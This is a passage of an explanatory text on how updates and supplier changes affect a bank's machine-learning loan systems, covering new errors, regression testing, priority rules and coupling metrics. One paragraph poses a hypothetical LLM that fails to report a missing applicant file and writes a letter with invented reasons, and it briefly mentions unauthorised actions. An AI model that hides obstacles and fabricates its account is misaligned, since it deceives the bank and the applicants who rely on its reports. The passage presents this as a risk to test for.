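| Total | 9,400 | 600 | 10,000 |

Half of the new model's errors are ones the old model did not make. The two accuracy figures cannot show this, because they are compatible with anywhere from zero to 600 such errors.

The new errors may also fall mostly on one group. Suppose 1,000 of the applicants are self-employed, and the old model made correct predictions for 700 of them. If 200 of the 300 new errors and only 50 of the 500 corrections concern these applicants, the new model makes correct predictions for 550. Accuracy for self-employed applicants falls from 70% to 55%, while accuracy for everyone else rises from 94.4% to 98.3%.

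Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, use the term "negative flips" for errors that a new model makes on cases the old model got right. They reduced these errors in image models by training the new model to imitate the old one, with extra weight on the cases the old one got right.

New errors can do more harm than old ones because people have adapted to the old ones. A loan officer may have learned to trust the model's predictions for nurses and double-check those for plumbers. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) found in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* that a more accurate update can make a person and a model less accurate as a team if the new errors occur where the person has learned to trust the model. They proposed penalizing new errors during training, so that developers can give up some of the gain in accuracy to keep the model consistent with the old version.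 Without retraining the model, the bank could also tell officers which kinds of applicant the new version handles worse.

Other software that depends on the model can break too. Sculley and colleagues warn about "undeclared consumers", such as a marketing team that uses logged loan scores to choose whom to offer a credit card. If the new model's scores run lower for everyone, the bank can adjust its own threshold, but without a similar adjustment the marketing team may send offers to riskier people.

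Improving one model can make a combination of models worse. Suppose three models vote on each application, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right 89.6% of the time. The bank replaces the first model with one that is right 85% of the time, but whose errors all occur in cases that the second model also gets wrong. The first two models are now both wrong in 15% of cases, which makes the majority wrong regardless of the third model's vote, and the majority is right only 84% of the time overall.

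### When a supplier makes the change

The bank does not control every update. Suppose the credit score it buys from a bureau used to overstate the risk of lending to farmers, and the loan model learned to compensate during training. If the bureau corrects the score without telling the bank, the model will still compensate, so it will underestimate farmers' risk and miss more defaulters. Sculley and colleagues use a similar case to argue that even improvements to an input can do harm.

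The LLM that drafts refusal letters is harder to manage, because the bank can neither see what the supplier changed nor retrain the model. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 became much better at telling prime numbers from composite ones, but GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, partly because it had become less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. A customer who relied on that instruction would have got worse answers without changing anything. These models are long out of date, but any new version could change several behaviours at once.

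Suppose the supplier of the bank's LLM releases a version that is less likely to take unauthorised actions, but also less likely to report problems that block its work, such as a missing file. The second change could matter more to the bank, because if the LLM cannot open an applicant's file and does not say so, it may write a fluent letter with invented reasons. The bank could instruct the LLM to report any missing file, and test whether it does. It could also make the software check that the file has loaded before requesting a letter, which does not depend on the LLM reporting the problem.

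### Setting priorities

When qualities conflict, the bank needs to decide in advance which ones it will protect. A single weighted score is risky because a model can win while breaking a limit the bank has set. Suppose the bank gives each of the four candidate models one point for each percentage point of defaulters caught and subtracts one for each percentage point of the gap between men and women. Candidate A wins with 62 points to B's 61.2, although A's gap is twice the permitted size.

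A better rule is to reject every model that breaks a mandatory limit, then choose among the rest. With the two-point limit on the gap, B and C remain, and the bank picks B because it catches more defaulters. If no model remains, someone with authority has to either relax a limit openly or pay for better data.

Priorities also depend on the setting. The car-industry practitioners in Habibullah's research weighed safety against cost, accuracy against usability and cost against comfort. A lender would find little use for those comparisons. Bosri and colleagues asked 777 people in the United States to choose between options that combined different levels of two risks. In a hiring scenario, one option was a system that strongly favoured brunettes but was otherwise correct, and another was a system that favoured nobody but was highly inaccurate. Other participants considered scenarios involving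 a mortgage lender, a health insurer or a prison system.

Preferences varied strongly with the scenario, and participants often regarded unfair or manipulated results as inaccurate. The survey offered no neutral option, so some choices may reflect weak opinions. The results still give the bank a reason to ask its own applicants instead of using a ranking from another industry.

### Architectural tactics and their side effects

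Developers can also improve a quality by using tactics in the design of the whole system. Indykov, Strüber and Wohlrab (2025), in *Architectural tactics to achieve quality attributes of machine-learning-enabled systems*, reviewed 206 sources and found 16 such tactics, with 85 potential trade-offs. The table shows six of the tactics.

| Tactic | Qualities that mostly gain | Qualities that mostly lose | Mixed evidence |
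|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning: training on data that stay where they are, such as at each branch | Resource efficiency | Accuracy, fairness, data quality | Security, reliability |
| Data encryption | Security, reliability, data quality | Resource efficiency, accuracy | |
| Containerisation: packaging a model with all the software it needs | Maintainability, portability, reliability, data quality | Resource efficiency, security | |
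| Rule-based models | Explainability | Accuracy | |
| Automated bias mitigation | Fairness, portability | Resource efficiency, accuracy | Reliability, data quality |
| Componentisation: dividing the system into separate parts | Maintainability, portability, reliability, explainability, accuracy | | |

The table is a useful list of side effects to check. For instance, a bank that adopted federated learning to protect customers' data would know to test whether the method had made its model less fair. The bank might also reconsider using the method, because Indykov and colleagues found reports of attackers extracting information from such systems.

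The reviewers' table is less useful for choosing between tactics, because its entries don't show how large each effect is. The reviewers rate encryption as bad for accuracy because one study found a slight decrease, and they give the same rating to tactics that may reduce accuracy much more. A blank entry can mean that nobody has studied the effect. The table shows no drawbacks for componentisation, but its entry for accuracy rests on one cited experiment from 2011.

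Even a well-supported improvement may not occur in practice. The reviewers rate putting a person in the loop as good for fairness, but if loan officers overruled more wrong flags for men than for women, the bank's system would become less fair. The three reviewers checked the trade-offs among themselves and say practitioners still need to validate them.

### Pinning versions and testing for regressions

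The bank can prevent silent changes by pinning a version, which means keeping an exact copy of a model or input in use until a replacement has passed its tests. For its own model, it has to keep the versions of the training data and configuration as well as the parameters, because developers need all three to find out why two models differ (*Scalability and Maintainability Challenges and Solutions in Machine Learning*, 2025). The configuration records details such as which fields to use and which days of faulty data to leave out. Sculley and colleagues note that in a mature system, the configuration can have more lines than the ordinary code.

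A pinned input goes out of date, and staff have to maintain several versions at once. With an LLM, the supplier may also retire the pinned version, so the bank's contract should require enough notice to test the next one.

To compare versions, the bank needs a regression suite, a fixed set of cases that it runs before every change. Using the same cases for both versions makes the comparison more precise, because the 9,200 cases that both loan models got right or both got wrong cancel out, leaving only the 500 corrections and 300 new errors. The net gain is 200 cases, with a 95% margin of about 1.96 × √800 ≈ 55, so accuracy improved by between about 1.4 and 2.6 percentage points.

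The test suite should count new errors separately for each group, since the overall gain hid the loss for self-employed applicants. It should also include cases that every version must pass, such as the letters to couples who applied jointly. The bank has to replace some ordinary cases from time to time, or its developers will gradually tune the system to the suite.

Sculley and colleagues also recommend testing the model with each input removed in turn. If accuracy hardly changes without a field, the bank can drop it, and outside changes to that field can no longer break the model. They give the example of a company that switches to new product numbers but leaves the old ones in its data. The model still uses the old numbers for some products, and fails when someone deletes them.

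### Modular design and how to measure it

Ordinary software is easier to change when its parts depend less on one another. Shome and colleagues' interviewees restructured their experimental code for this reason. Some wrote a common interface for all their data sources, so they could add a source without rewriting all the code that used the data.

Engineers measure such dependence as coupling. A common metric counts how many other classes (units of code) each class uses or is used by, and research has treated an average above nine as high. This count omits dependence through shared data, which is important in ML systems. For example, one file may write the loan records to disk, and another may split them into training and test sets. Neither refers to the other's code, but changing the records' format can break both.

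Habibullah, Garcia Diaz and colleagues, in *Maintainability Definition, Scoping, and Measurement for Machine Learning Systems*, therefore changed the metric to count data and model files as well. For a code file C:

CBO_ML(C) = (number of other code files coupled to C) + (number of data or model files coupled to C)

A file that works with three other code files, one dataset and one saved model has a coupling of five instead of three. The researchers tried this way of counting on ten popular open-source projects, including face-recognition programs and chatbots.

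| Part of the system | Average coupling, code only | Average coupling with data and model files |
|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | 10.23 | 10.28 |
| Training pipeline | 18.07 | 18.18 |
| Code that loads or uses models | 16.05 | 16.06 |
| Code unrelated to ML | 13.81 | 13.81 |
| Whole system | 14.79 | 14.81 |

The new metric raised the average for whole systems by only 0.14% and changed the result for four of the ten. The effect was small partly because few code files opened data files directly, and partly because the researchers' tool analyzed the code without running it, so it missed any data file whose name the program works out as it runs. The researchers plan to try a tool that observes running programs, which might find more links between code and data files.

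The metric's main weakness is that it counts every link equally, which a better tool would not change. The training pipeline's link to the 50,000 past loans adds one to the total, as does a link to a file that formats dates, even though changing the loans can alter every prediction and the date file affects only a few lines on a screen. The low increase therefore does not show that data dependence is a minor problem. Habibullah and colleagues also say that their results support earlier claims that ML systems are more tightly coupled than traditional ones, but they did not measure any traditional systems. They did find that training pipelines tend to be the most coupled part of an ML project, which suggests that developers should start there when dividing up the code.

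Tidy code makes an ML system easier to retrain and test, but it does not separate the parameters inside the model. To separate them, the bank would need several models, such as one for salaried applicants and one for self-employed ones. It could then retrain one without affecting the others, but each would learn from fewer loans. Rodolfa and colleagues saw a related problem when they chose the best model separately for each ethnic group. The method worked less well for Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of the Kansas data, probably because a model that looked best on so few people did so partly by chance. The method became competitive with a single model only when they resampled the data to raise that share above 20%. The bank should therefore split off a group only if it has enough loans both to train a separate model and to test it.
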